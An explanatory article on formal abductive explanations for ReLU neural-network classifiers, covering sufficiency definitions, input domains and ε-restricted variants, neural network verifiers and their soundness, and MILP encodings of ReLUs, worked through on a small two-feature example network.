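# Formal abductive explanations for neural networks with continuous inputs

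## Neural classifiers, input ranges and formal verification

A formal abductive explanation of a neural network's prediction is a minimal set of input features whose observed values guarantee that prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is one input variable of the network, such as a pixel or a patient's age. *Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) gives the example of a network that approves a loan for a 30-year-old applicant who earns 5,000, has a job and has a good loan history. One possible explanation is the pair "good loan history, employed". If that explanation is correct, the network approves every employed applicant with a good loan history, at any income and any age.

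When income and age are real numbers, a claim about every combination of them covers infinitely many cases. Researchers who compute abductive explanations therefore use methods from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves statements about programs instead of testing them. The proof concerns only the network, so the bank may still be wrong to lend.

### ReLU classifiers and their input domains

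A classifier assigns each input to one of a finite number of classes. In a feed-forward network, the computation runs in one direction through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds the results and a constant (its bias), and passes the sum z through an activation function. The usual choice in this field is ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed when the network's predictions are explained.

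The last layer has one neuron per class and no ReLU. Its outputs are the scores, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Many networks then use softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so anyone who needs only the predicted class can omit it, as Queiroz and colleagues do.

ReLU is linear on either side of zero, so a network built from ReLUs is piecewise linear. Its inputs fall into finitely many regions, and within each region the scores are linear functions of the features. This matters for proofs because solvers for linear constraints can analyze such a function exactly.

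The phrase "whatever values the other features take" also needs a limit, which is the input domain. This is the set of inputs over which the guarantee must hold, usually one closed interval per feature. Queiroz and colleagues give the examples of a person's height, from 0.5 to 2.1 metres, and a pixel's brightness, from 0 to 255. In *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues defend the use of finite intervals by arguing that a network learns from finite data and behaves unpredictably far outside the range of that data. A guarantee that holds for incomes up to 10,000 may fail at 20,000. Because the intervals are independent of each other, the guarantee must also cover combinations that never occur in life, such as a five-year-old with thirty years of work experience.

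### A network to check by hand

Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, use a network small enough to work through on paper. It has two features, two hidden neurons and two classes, A and B, and all its biases are zero:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- score A = h1 + h2
- score B = h1 − h2

x1 ranges over [0, 0.7] and x2 over [0.2, 0.5]. The input to explain is x1 = 0.7, x2 = 0.2. At this input, h1 = 0.9 and h2 = 0.5, so A scores 1.4, B scores 0.4, and the network predicts A.

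Subtracting one score from the other gives the decision rule:

A − B = (h1 + h2) − (h1 − h2) = 2·h2 = 2·ReLU(x1 − x2)

The neuron h1 cancels out of the difference between scores A and B, which is positive when x1 > x2 and zero otherwise. A therefore wins when x1 > x2, where A equals 2·x1 and B equals 2·x2. Everywhere else, the two classes tie with a score of x1 + x2.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | A | B | Result |
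|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.4 | A wins |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | A wins |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | A wins |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | tie |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | tie |

In this example class B never wins, so A can lose its prediction only through a tie, and the result depends on how ties are treated. Gomes and colleagues count a prediction as kept only if its score is strictly greater than every other score, so a tie is a failure. Kolárik and colleagues, in a small example of their own, award ties to the first class. Under that rule the network above would predict A on its whole domain, and there would be nothing to explain. Under the strict rule, the line x1 = x2 cuts the domain into two halves of equal area, and A wins on one of them.

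### Statements about every input

Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write a verification query as an implication that must hold for every input x: if x lies in a set X, then the output f(x) lies in a set Y. For a classifier, Y is typically the set of outputs in which class c has the highest score. The best-known queries concern robustness, where X contains every input within a small distance ε of a given one. For abductive explanations, X is instead a box in which some features are fixed at single values and the rest range over their whole intervals.

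A counterexample is an input in X whose output falls outside Y. The input (0.3, 0.4) refutes the query "A wins on the whole domain", since both scores are 0.7 there. The query "A wins whenever x1 is at least 0.6" is true because x2 never exceeds 0.5, and that comparison covers infinitely many inputs at once. A verifier is a program that looks for arguments of this kind in networks too large to rearrange by hand. Most verifiers receive the query as a description of the counterexample. They return "sat" when they find one and "unsat" when they prove that none exists. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a contest in which every tool works this way.

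Running the network on many sampled points can refute a query, since one bad point is enough, but it cannot establish one. In the example network, with x1 fixed at 0.5 and x2 ranging from 0.2 to 0.5, A wins at every value of x2 except 0.5, which a random draw from the interval hits with probability zero. Sampling can also miss a whole interval of bad points. With x1 at 0.499, the bad points run from 0.499 to 0.5, which is 1/300 of the range, and a hundred independent random draws all miss them about 72% of the time.

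Checking a regular grid of inputs is also not a proof unless it is combined with a bound on how much the scores can change between neighbouring grid points, and such a bound is itself a claim about every input. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, have 784 pixels, so a grid with ten values per pixel has 10^784 points.

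Adversarial attacks are a cleverer kind of search. They follow the network's gradients, the directions in which its scores change fastest, towards an input that the network misclassifies. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) showed in *SoundnessBench* that these attacks can still miss counterexamples. They chose counterexamples in advance and trained networks to misclassify exactly those points while resisting attacks elsewhere. They then ran a stronger attack and discarded every case in which it succeeded. This left 26 networks with 206 counterexamples that exist by construction but that the attacks had not found.

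Sampling can still be a good guide in ordinary cases. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, samples the network, refines the most promising points, and answers "unsat" when nothing it has computed breaks the property. Its developer calls those answers "high-confidence but unsound". Ladner and colleagues counted only two faulty results for it, against 559 instances solved. However, its "unsat" answers cannot guarantee that an explanation is correct.

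### What a verifier promises

A verifier is sound if it never proves a false statement, and complete if it always ends in a proof or a counterexample. Liu and colleagues treat termination as a separate requirement, while *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) includes finite running time in the definition of completeness. All the methods in the survey by Liu and colleagues are sound, but some give up completeness for speed. They compute a set that certainly contains every possible output but may be too large. If this set extends outside Y, these methods cannot determine whether the real outputs do too, so the result is "unknown".

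If the verifier returns "unknown", the explanation may keep a superfluous feature. A false proof is much more serious because it removes a feature that the prediction depended on, so the explanation no longer guarantees the prediction.

Completeness also guarantees an answer in finite time, but finding it can take long. One benchmark in the 2026 competition was developed from 60,000 robustness queries on image classifiers trained for provable robustness. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which later won the competition, could not decide 2,994 of the queries within 1,000 seconds each.

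A verification method can be sound in theory while the program that implements it has bugs. Zhou and colleagues used their planted counterexamples to find bugs in α,β-CROWN and two other well-known verifiers, Marabou and NeuralSAT. They also recall the 2023 competition, where Marabou appeared to verify every instance of a benchmark of vision transformers (image networks of a more elaborate design). Those proofs turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances, with one result that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT had 94 such results. A proof from a current verifier is therefore strong evidence, though somewhat short of mathematical certainty, and its strength depends on the verifier.

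A subtler gap is that many verification methods treat the network as a function on real numbers, whereas computers run it with rounded ones. In the example network, if x1 exceeds x2 by the smallest step the machine can represent, A has the higher exact score, but the two computed scores can round to the same number. Ladner and colleagues put such borderline cases in a special category. Under a rule they call a compromise, a tool gets full points for a counterexample that meets the output conditions only within a tolerance of 0.0001, but that counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof.

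### Scores, subsets and the origin of the idea

The most widely used explanation methods score each feature instead of returning a subset of features. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), samples inputs near the one being explained and fits a simple linear model to the network's predictions there; features with large coefficients count as important. SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), assigns each feature an importance value for one prediction. Near the input (0.7, 0.2), the example network's margin A − B is exactly 2·x1 − 2·x2, so a linear model fitted to the margin there gives both features the same weight with opposite signs. These weights describe the network accurately near that input, but they don't show what happens when x2 moves across its whole range. A method that returns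 a subset of features gives {x1}, because with x1 at 0.7, A wins for every x2 in the domain. However, the subset doesn't show that a larger x2 shrinks the margin.

The subset idea began with yes-or-no features. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) asked which features could be fixed so that changing the others would never change the decision. They called the smallest such sets prime-implicant explanations, after the logic term for a set of conditions that forces a formula to be true and contains nothing superfluous. In their running example, a university classifier rejects a first-time applicant who has work experience but failed the entrance exam and has poor grades. The failed exam and poor grades are enough to explain the rejection. With four features there are only sixteen possible applicants, so the paper could list them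 all in a table. Shih, Choi and Darwiche could also go through all 65,536 possible inputs to a sixteen-feature classifier built on votes in the US Congress. They placed Anchors, a relative of LIME, in the same family, although an anchor is a subset of features that preserves the prediction with high probability rather than always.

Real-valued features rule out any such table. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (AAAI 2019), avoided the need for one by treating explanation as abduction, the search for hypotheses that entail an observation. The hypotheses are the feature values and the observation is the prediction. Their method accepts any model that can be written as constraints for a suitable solver, and they tested it on neural networks. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, renamed prime-implicant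 explanations "sufficient reasons", and Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, confirm that both terms mean the same as "abductive explanations". According to *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), later researchers limited the guarantee to a neighbourhood of the observed input and used neural network verifiers to answer the queries, first for text and then for images.

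## When a set of features is sufficient

Let v be the observed input, c the class that the network predicts for it, and D the input domain. A set S of features is sufficient for the prediction if:

for every x in D: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then the network predicts c at x.

The quantifier covers whole inputs, so the features outside S can all change at once, in any combination. A single counterexample makes S insufficient. Freeing a feature means removing it from S and letting it vary over its allowed range.

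In the example network, A wins exactly when x1 > x2, and the input to explain is (0.7, 0.2). Two features give four candidate sets:

- {x1, x2} is sufficient for a trivial reason: the only input that agrees with v on both features is v.
- {x1} is sufficient, because x2 never exceeds 0.5.
- {x2} is not. At (0.1, 0.2), x2 has its observed value and the classes tie.
- The empty set would be sufficient only if A won on the whole domain, and the tie at (0.3, 0.4) rules that out.

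### Limiting how far freed features move

Sufficiency over full ranges is hard to achieve when an input has many features. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, encountered this problem with networks that classify the sentiment of film reviews and tweets. Such a network receives each word as an embedding, a vector of real numbers that lies close to the vectors of similar words. They argue that if words outside the explanation can be replaced by any vector, the explanation will usually have to contain the whole text.

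They therefore give each word w a bounded set B(w) of allowed replacements. A subset of the words is a "robust explanation" if the prediction stays the same for every allowed replacement of the other words. The simplest B(w) is a ball containing every vector within distance ε of the original one. Even this ball can be too large. At ε = 0.1, the smallest explanation for the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" was already the whole review. Their alternative is the smallest box containing the vectors of the k words nearest to w. This bases B(w) on words the reviewer might have written instead, although most points in the box correspond to no word.

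Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again*, put the idea in a general form that works for any classifier:

for every x in D: if xᵢ = vᵢ for every i in S, and x lies within distance ε of v, then the network predicts c at x.

A minimal set of this kind is a distance-restricted explanation, the subject of *Distance-Restricted Explanations* (2024). Huang and Marques-Silva illustrate the difference with a classifier on three unbounded features. It returns class 1 if x1 lies strictly between 0 and 2 and 4·x1 is at least x2 + x3. The input is (1, 1, 1). If the features can take any value, none of them can be freed, because x1 = 0 breaks the first condition and a large enough x2 or x3 breaks the second. If the changes to all three features may add up to at most 1, x2 + x3 cannot exceed 3, so fixing x1 alone is sufficient.

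That example measures distance as the sum of the changes. Work on images mostly uses l∞, the largest change in any single feature, and so does the rest of this section unless otherwise noted. With l∞, the allowed region is again a box, in which each feature runs from vᵢ − ε to vᵢ + ε, cut off at the ends of its full range. Once ε is larger than the widest range, the box is the whole domain and the two definitions are the same.

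### One notion under several names

The literature has no settled terminology. Huang and Marques-Silva use "weak abductive explanation" for a sufficient set that may contain superfluous features. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) call such a set a "sufficient explanation" in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*. "Sufficient reason" is ambiguous, because Darwiche and Hirth used it for a minimal set, while *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) uses it for any sufficient set.

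| Term | Used by | Range of the freed features | Minimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| abductive explanation | Gomes and colleagues | full | yes |
| sufficient reason | Darwiche and Hirth | full | yes |
| sufficient reason | Bassan, Eliav and Gur | depends on the variant | not necessarily |
| weak abductive explanation | Huang and Marques-Silva | full or within ε | not necessarily |
| robust explanation | La Malfa and colleagues | a bounded set for each word | not necessarily |
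| sufficient explanation | Bassan and colleagues | within ε | not necessarily |

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) defines the weak version and calls it an "abductive explanation" too, so anyone comparing explanation sizes across papers has to check which kind of set each paper counted.

The meaning of "feature" also varies between papers. La Malfa and colleagues treat each word as one feature, although the network receives it as many numbers. For colour images, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues fix or free a pixel's three colour values together, so a 32 by 32 pixel image has 1,024 features instead of 3,072.

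### Robustness as the case of the empty set

If S is empty, every x agrees with v on S. The empty set is therefore sufficient exactly when the network predicts c everywhere within distance ε of v, which is the definition of local robustness (ε-robustness) at v.

Because of this identity, a verifier that can prove robustness can also check sufficiency, provided that it lets the user fix some features at single values. The identity also links distance-restricted explanations to adversarial examples, which are inputs within ε of v that get another class. If the network is not robust at v, such examples exist, and the explanation is a set of features that rules them all out when fixed at their values in v. Huang and Marques-Silva describe it as a reason for the model not to have an adversarial example. This is narrower than an explanation of why the network chose the class.

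The two questions differ most when the explanation is empty. A user who asks why an image was classified as a "7" then learns only that no disturbance up to ε could have changed the result, not which strokes mattered. At a given ε, more robust networks produce empty explanations more often.

### Two monotonicity facts

If a set S of features is sufficient, then every set T of features that contains S is also sufficient. This is because any x in the domain that agrees with v on T also agrees with v on S, so the network predicts c at x.

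Second, shrinking the domain also preserves sufficiency. If S is sufficient over D and D′ is a subset of D, then any x in D′ that agrees with v on S is also in D, so the network predicts c for x.

If T is insufficient, so is every subset of T, because a counterexample to T agrees with v on all of them. La Malfa and colleagues use this to test for bias. They call a decision biased if changing only protected words, such as the name of a film's director, can alter it. The set of all unprotected words is then insufficient, so every explanation must include a protected word. A single query determines whether this is the case. Methods that build a minimal set by testing features one at a time also rely on the fact that subsets of an insufficient set are insufficient.

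The second fact means that sufficiency at a larger ε is a stronger guarantee. A set that is sufficient over the full ranges is sufficient at every ε, but a proof at ε = 0.01 does not establish sufficiency at ε = 0.02.

### The example network at growing distances

The observed values are 0.7 for x1, the top of its range, and 0.2 for x2, the bottom of its range. Within distance ε, x1 can therefore fall to 0.7 − ε, but not below 0, and x2 can rise to 0.2 + ε, but not above 0.5.

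With both features free, the worst point is the corner (0.7 − ε, 0.2 + ε). A wins there if 0.7 − ε > 0.2 + ε, or ε < 0.25. At ε = 0.25 the classes tie at (0.45, 0.45). With x2 fixed at 0.2, A wins if 0.7 − ε > 0.2, or ε < 0.5. With x1 fixed at 0.7, A wins at every distance.

| ε | Sufficient sets | Abductive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.25 | ∅, {x1}, {x2}, {x1, x2} | ∅ |
| from 0.25 to just below 0.5 | {x1}, {x2}, {x1, x2} | {x1} and {x2} |
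| 0.5 or more, and full ranges | {x1}, {x1, x2} | {x1} |

As ε grows, the list of sufficient sets only loses members, as the second monotonicity fact requires. The number of minimal sets, however, goes from one to two and back to one in this example. This contradicts Huang and Marques-Silva's remark that the number of distance-restricted explanations never decreases with ε. They go on to state the weaker, correct result that a set that is insufficient at some distance stays insufficient at every larger one.

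In the middle row, either feature can be freed while the other stays fixed, but freeing both allows the tie at (0.45, 0.45). For this reason, Boumazouza and colleagues warn against freeing several features together just because each passed its own check.

The explanation depends just as much on other details of the domain. Without the cut-off at 0.5, x2 could rise to 0.7 at ε = 0.5 and tie with x1, so the explanation would need both features. If ε limits the sum of the two changes instead of the larger one, the empty set is sufficient until ε reaches 0.5, when {x1} becomes the explanation, and {x2} is never an explanation.

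So "nothing", "x1 or x2", "x1" and "both" are all correct explanations of the same prediction by the same network. An explanation is incomplete without its domain, and comparing the sizes of two explanations means little if their domains differ.

### How authors choose ε

Published work gives little justification for any particular choice of ε, although much depends on it. Huang and Marques-Silva say in a footnote that the choice is up to the user and depends on how many inputs the explanation should cover or how much robustness the user wants. Their experiments use 0.05 and 0.1 on 45 small networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with five normalised features and 300 ReLUs. Runs took longer with the larger value because the verifier had more space to search.

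Researchers restrict the distance largely because full-range explanations take so much computation. Huang and Marques-Silva put the limit for such explanations at about twenty ReLUs when they wrote.

For images, Boumazouza and colleagues give the usual argument that a small l∞ ball models noise too faint to see. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues use a radius of 0.01 for MNIST and for GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs, because benchmarks in the verification competition commonly use that value. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they reduce the radius to 0.001 because they found the network trained on it "to be not very robust".

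If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, one step on the standard scale of 0 to 255 is about 0.004. A distance of 0.001 is about a quarter of a step, so although the proof covers infinitely many points, the original is the only one that can be saved as an ordinary 8-bit image. At a distance of 0.01, each pixel can move by up to two steps in either direction.

A single ε is also awkward for tabular data. With ε = 0.1 after normalisation, a loan applicant's age and income can each change by a tenth of its range, but there is no reason to expect those changes to be equally plausible. Where a measurement error is known in advance, such as the tolerance of a sensor, it would be a better basis for choosing ε.

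### How often sampled subsets are sufficient

Anchors, a method related to LIME, and SIS ("sufficient input subsets") both search for a subset of features with roughly the property defined above, but they sample values for the freed features instead of proving that the property holds. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues ran both methods on 100 images and counted how many of the subsets were sufficient.

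| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors, sufficient | 25% | 3% | 17% |
| Anchors, average time | 0.56 s | 1.17 s | 0.14 s |
| SIS, sufficient | 22% | 0% | 6% |
| SIS, average time | 323 s | 554 s | 95 s |

The paper's own method, which runs verification queries on reduced networks, returned a sufficient set every time. It took two minutes per image on MNIST and nearly three hours on GTSRB.

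These are poor results for the sampling methods, especially since the domains are so small. By the second monotonicity fact, a subset that fails within 0.01 also fails over the full range of brightness. However, Anchors is designed to find subsets that preserve the prediction only with high probability, under its own way of altering the input, so a subset can meet that standard and still have a counterexample. The verifier used here is also incomplete, so some subsets counted as insufficient may only be unproven, though a user still has no guarantee that they are sufficient.

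La Malfa and colleagues also found that anchors for text often lacked robustness. They compare anchors with sufficient sets. An anchor's precision is the probability that the prediction stays the same when the other features vary at random, and every sufficient set has precision 1. With real-valued features, though, a set with precision 1 may not be sufficient. In the example network, fixing x1 at 0.5 gives precision 1 despite the tie at x2 = 0.5. To repair an anchor, they keep its words and search for the fewest extra words that make the set sufficient. This search always has a solution because the whole text is sufficient.

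### Inputs that never occur

A more basic objection is that "every x in D" includes impossible inputs, such as a five-year-old with thirty years of work experience. Bassan, Eliav and Gur point out that mixing observed values with arbitrary ones tends to produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, for which the network's output may be meaningless. Sampling methods then give wrong results about whether a subset is sufficient.

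A formal method's guarantee remains true when unrealistic inputs are included, but it is stronger than necessary. An unrealistic counterexample counts as much as a realistic one, so it can force the explanation to include a feature that would be unnecessary for every real applicant. Considering only inputs within a small distance of the original reduces this problem, since a slightly altered photograph is still plausible, but it also excludes most realistic inputs.

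Bassan, Eliav and Gur address this by training the network to output a set of features along with its class. During training they also feed it mixed inputs in which only that set keeps its observed values, so such mixtures become part of its training data. This method requires a new training run and doesn't prove that the set is sufficient. The version meant to imitate a guarantee within ε uses an adversarial attack to pick values for the other features, rather than checking all possible values.

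#### Constraints between features

Another answer is to specify which inputs are possible and quantify only over those. Gorji and Rubin took up this idea in *Sufficient Reasons for Classifier Decisions in the Presence of Domain Constraints* (2022). Cooper and Amgoud examine its consequences for features with finitely many values in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (2024). Their starting definition is the one above, except that the condition must hold "for every x in D that satisfies the constraints".

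Constraints shrink the domain, so every set that was sufficient before stays sufficient, and other sets may become sufficient too. Suppose x1 + x2 were at least 0.6 for every real input to the example network. Then x2 = 0.2 would force x1 to be at least 0.4, and {x2} would become an explanation alongside {x1}. Cooper and Amgoud prove that every explanation found without constraints contains one that is valid with them, which may be shorter.

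Some of the new explanations are misleading, however. One of their examples has two yes-or-no features, f1 and f2, and a classifier that uses only f1 and returns 1 when f1 = 0. A constraint excludes the combination f1 = 1, f2 = 0. For the input (0, 0), f2 = 0 is now an explanation by itself, because it forces f1 = 0. Since the classifier doesn't use f2, this explanation reflects a regularity in the data rather than the classifier's behaviour.

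A single prediction can have a great many explanations. In one example, the classifier copies the last of n features, and a constraint makes that feature 1 exactly when at least ⌊n/2⌋ of the others are 1. With 21 features, all set to 1, any ten of the first twenty form an explanation. That makes 184,756 explanations, in addition to the last feature alone.

Cooper and Amgoud filter sufficient sets by coverage, the set of possible inputs that match an explanation. They discard a sufficient set if another one covers all the same inputs and more. If a classifier outputs yes for all women, "is pregnant" is replaced by "is a woman". This removes the superfluous explanations in both examples, but it makes the search much harder. Even without constraints, checking whether one set is sufficient is co-NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Using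 a sample of possible inputs, such as a dataset, takes much less computation, but the resulting explanations may no longer be coherent with one another.

Someone also has to supply the constraints. Omitting one only makes explanations longer than necessary. A wrong constraint is worse because it excludes inputs that do occur, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. A bank can specify that a person's years of work can't exceed their age, but no one has a list of rules that separates natural photographs from all other grids of pixels.

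#### Accepting rare exceptions

The remaining answer gives up "every". In the version that Bassan, Eliav and Gur define, a set S is probabilistically sufficient if

Pr(the network predicts c at z, given that z agrees with v on S) ≥ 1 − δ,

where z is drawn from a chosen distribution and δ is the tolerated share of exceptions. If both features of the example network are uniform on their ranges, the probability for the input (0.7, 0.2) is 50% with nothing fixed, 71% with x2 fixed and 100% with x1 fixed. At a threshold of 70%, {x2} would pass.

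Explanations can become noticeably shorter. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) reports results for naive Bayes classifiers, which are far simpler than neural networks. On a mushroom dataset with 23 features, the average size fell from 10.3 features for exact explanations to 7.7 at a threshold of 98% and 6.9 at 95%. On census data with 13 features, the average with the same algorithm setting stayed at 6.8 features even at a threshold of 90%.

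This answers the objection if the distribution matches real applicants, because impossible combinations of feature values then get no weight. A uniform distribution is much easier to sample, but it gives those combinations as much weight as any others.

The relaxation also breaks the first monotonicity fact. The example network also assigns the input (0.3, 0.2) to A. With no features fixed, the network predicts A on 50% of the domain. With x1 fixed at 0.3, it predicts A only when x2 is below 0.3, which is a third of x2's range. At a threshold of 50%, the empty set therefore passes but {x1} fails. As a result, a procedure that removes one feature at a time can stop at a set that has a much smaller acceptable subset. Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2024) call exact computation "most often unrealistic" and instead compute locally minimal sets, from which no single feature can be removed without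 missing the threshold.

For ReLU networks, Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that finding the smallest sufficient set within distance ε is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class believed to be harder than NP. The probabilistic version is hard for NP^PP, also believed to be harder than NP, in which checking a candidate involves something like counting the inputs that keep the prediction. The problem becomes NP-complete only under a much cruder relaxation, which replaces the freed features with one fixed baseline so that a single run of the network checks a set. The result then depends on the baseline. In the example, {x2} passes if the baseline value of x1 is 0.35 and fails if it is 0. Huang and Marques-Silva thought it unlikely that practical methods for the probabilistic version would ever scale to deep networks.

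## Checking sufficiency with a solver

Checking whether a set S of features is sufficient means searching until a counterexample turns up or a proof rules it out. Ignatiev and colleagues hand this search to a general-purpose constraint solver. The solver receives:

- the input domain and the network, written as constraints;
- the equation xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S;
- the negated prediction, "some other class scores at least as high as c".

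The solver then searches for values that satisfy all of these constraints at once. If it finds some, the feature values among them form a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, it returns "unsatisfiable", and S is sufficient. This works because premises entail a conclusion exactly when no assignment of values makes the premises true and the conclusion false.

The negated prediction is a single inequality when there are two classes, and an "or" of nine inequalities when there are ten. The user can run the nine as separate searches or encode the "or" with extra binary variables. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) first drops every class whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of some other class, which leaves fewer inequalities to check.

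Two kinds of solver can do the search. A mixed integer linear programming (MILP) solver handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It normally finds the solution that optimizes an objective, but without an objective it only decides whether a solution exists. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines a search over true-or-false choices with procedures for arithmetic. The network's weighted sums are already linear, so only the ReLUs need special handling in either solver.

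### A ReLU as linear constraints

Let z be a neuron's weighted sum and y = max(0, z) its output. The encoding adds a binary variable a, which is 1 when the neuron is active (y = z) and 0 when it is inactive (y = 0). Ignatiev and colleagues use the indicator form, here with their two cases swapped so that a has the same meaning throughout:

- z = y − s
- y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0
- if a = 1, then s ≤ 0
- if a = 0, then y ≤ 0
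- a is 0 or 1

The first line splits the sum z into a positive part y and a negative part s. This line alone doesn't determine y and s, since z = 2 could be 2 − 0 or 5 − 3. The two "if" lines determine them by forcing one part to be zero. When a = 1, s is 0 and y equals z, so z must be at least 0. When a = 0, y is 0 and z equals −s, so z must be at most 0.

Tjeng and colleagues use the big-M form, which has no "if" lines but requires known bounds l ≤ z ≤ u, with l negative and u positive:

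- y ≥ z
- y ≥ 0
- y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)
- y ≤ u·a
- a is 0 or 1

With a = 1, the third line becomes y ≤ z, which together with the first gives y = z. The fourth becomes y ≤ u, which excludes nothing. With a = 0, the fourth line becomes y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and the first then requires z ≤ 0. The third becomes y ≤ z − l, which excludes nothing because z is at least l. The name comes from older versions that used one large constant M in place of both −l and u.

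The bounds strongly affect the running time, but not which solutions are correct. A MILP solver starts by letting a take any value between 0 and 1. The permitted pairs (z, y) then fill a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u) instead of lying on the bent line of the ReLU. If this relaxed problem doesn't settle the question, the solver branches by setting a to 0 in one copy and 1 in another, and solves a linear program for each. Wider bounds make the triangle larger and usually lead to more branching.

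Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of looser bounds on an image classifier with 4,804 ReLUs. Their verifier took 3.5 seconds per image on average. With the bounds l and u replaced by −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, it took 4,598 seconds. Nearly all of that time went into computing bounds for the later layers, and those bounds depend on how the earlier layers are encoded.

Ignatiev and colleagues chose the indicator form because it works without bounds. Queiroz and colleagues also use it, but add upper bounds on y and s to help the solver.

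### Bounds and stable neurons

Interval arithmetic is the quickest way to get bounds. To find the lowest possible sum, it takes the lower end of every input with a positive weight and the upper end of every input with a negative weight. The highest sum uses the opposite ends. In the example network, with both features free:

- x1 + x2 lies between 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 and 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2, so h1 lies in [0.2, 1.2].
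- x1 − x2 lies between 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, so h2 lies in [0, 0.5].
- A = h1 + h2 lies in [0.2, 1.7].
- B = h1 − h2 lies in [−0.3, 1.2].

The intervals for h1 and h2 are exact, but those for the scores are too wide because interval arithmetic treats h1 and h2 as if they could vary independently. h1 reaches 1.2 only when x2 = 0.5, and h2 reaches 0.5 only when x2 = 0.2, so they cannot take both values at once, and A can never exceed 1.4. The input features do vary independently, so the bounds on the first layer's sums are always exact, but errors accumulate in deeper layers.

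The solver can compute tighter bounds by maximising and then minimising a neuron's sum, subject to the constraints of the layers before it. These bounds are exact if the binary variables stay binary, but computing each one is a hard problem. Letting the variables take fractional values turns each problem into a linear program, which is faster to solve and gives valid but looser bounds.

Tjeng and colleagues try interval arithmetic first and use linear programs only for neurons whose sign that doesn't determine. This cut the total time in their test from 7.8 to 3.5 seconds. Gomes and colleagues compute tight bounds once, right after training, and reuse them for all later explanations.

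A neuron is stable if the sign of z is known, and a stable neuron needs no binary variable. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always active and the equation y = z replaces the whole encoding. If u is at most 0, the equation is y = 0. A neuron with l below 0 and u above 0 is unstable, and the solver may have to examine both cases. In the example network, h1 is stable and h2 is unstable, so the encoding needs one binary variable.

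The number of unstable neurons often says more about the running time than the size of the network does. Tjeng and colleagues report these averages for robustness checks on networks trained to be robust:

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional, trained with provable bounds | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| MNIST, same architecture, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
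| MNIST, one hidden layer | 500 | 298 | 312 s |
| CIFAR-10, residual | 107,496 | 1,906 | 15 s |

The smallest network took the longest to check, so network size doesn't reliably predict checking time. The number of unstable neurons doesn't fully predict it either, since the CIFAR-10 network had the most and was still quick to check.

These checks let every pixel change by at most 0.1 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Bounds help much less when features can vary over their full ranges. In 8 of the 14 networks that Gomes and colleagues tested, bounds computed over the whole input domain removed no binary variables, and in the other six they removed at most 23%. Fixing features narrows the intervals again, so a check with many fixed features tends to have fewer unstable neurons.

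### The example network in the solver

Suppose S = {x1}. The constraints are x1 = 0.7 and 0.2 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.5. The sum x1 + x2 lies in [0.9, 1.2] and x1 − x2 in [0.2, 0.5], so both neurons are stable:

- h1 = 0.7 + x2
- h2 = 0.7 − x2
- h1 − h2 ≥ h1 + h2 (the negated prediction, B ≥ A)

The last line simplifies to h2 ≤ 0, which requires x2 ≥ 0.7. Since x2 is at most 0.5, no solution exists. The solver returns "unsatisfiable" without any branching, so {x1} is sufficient.

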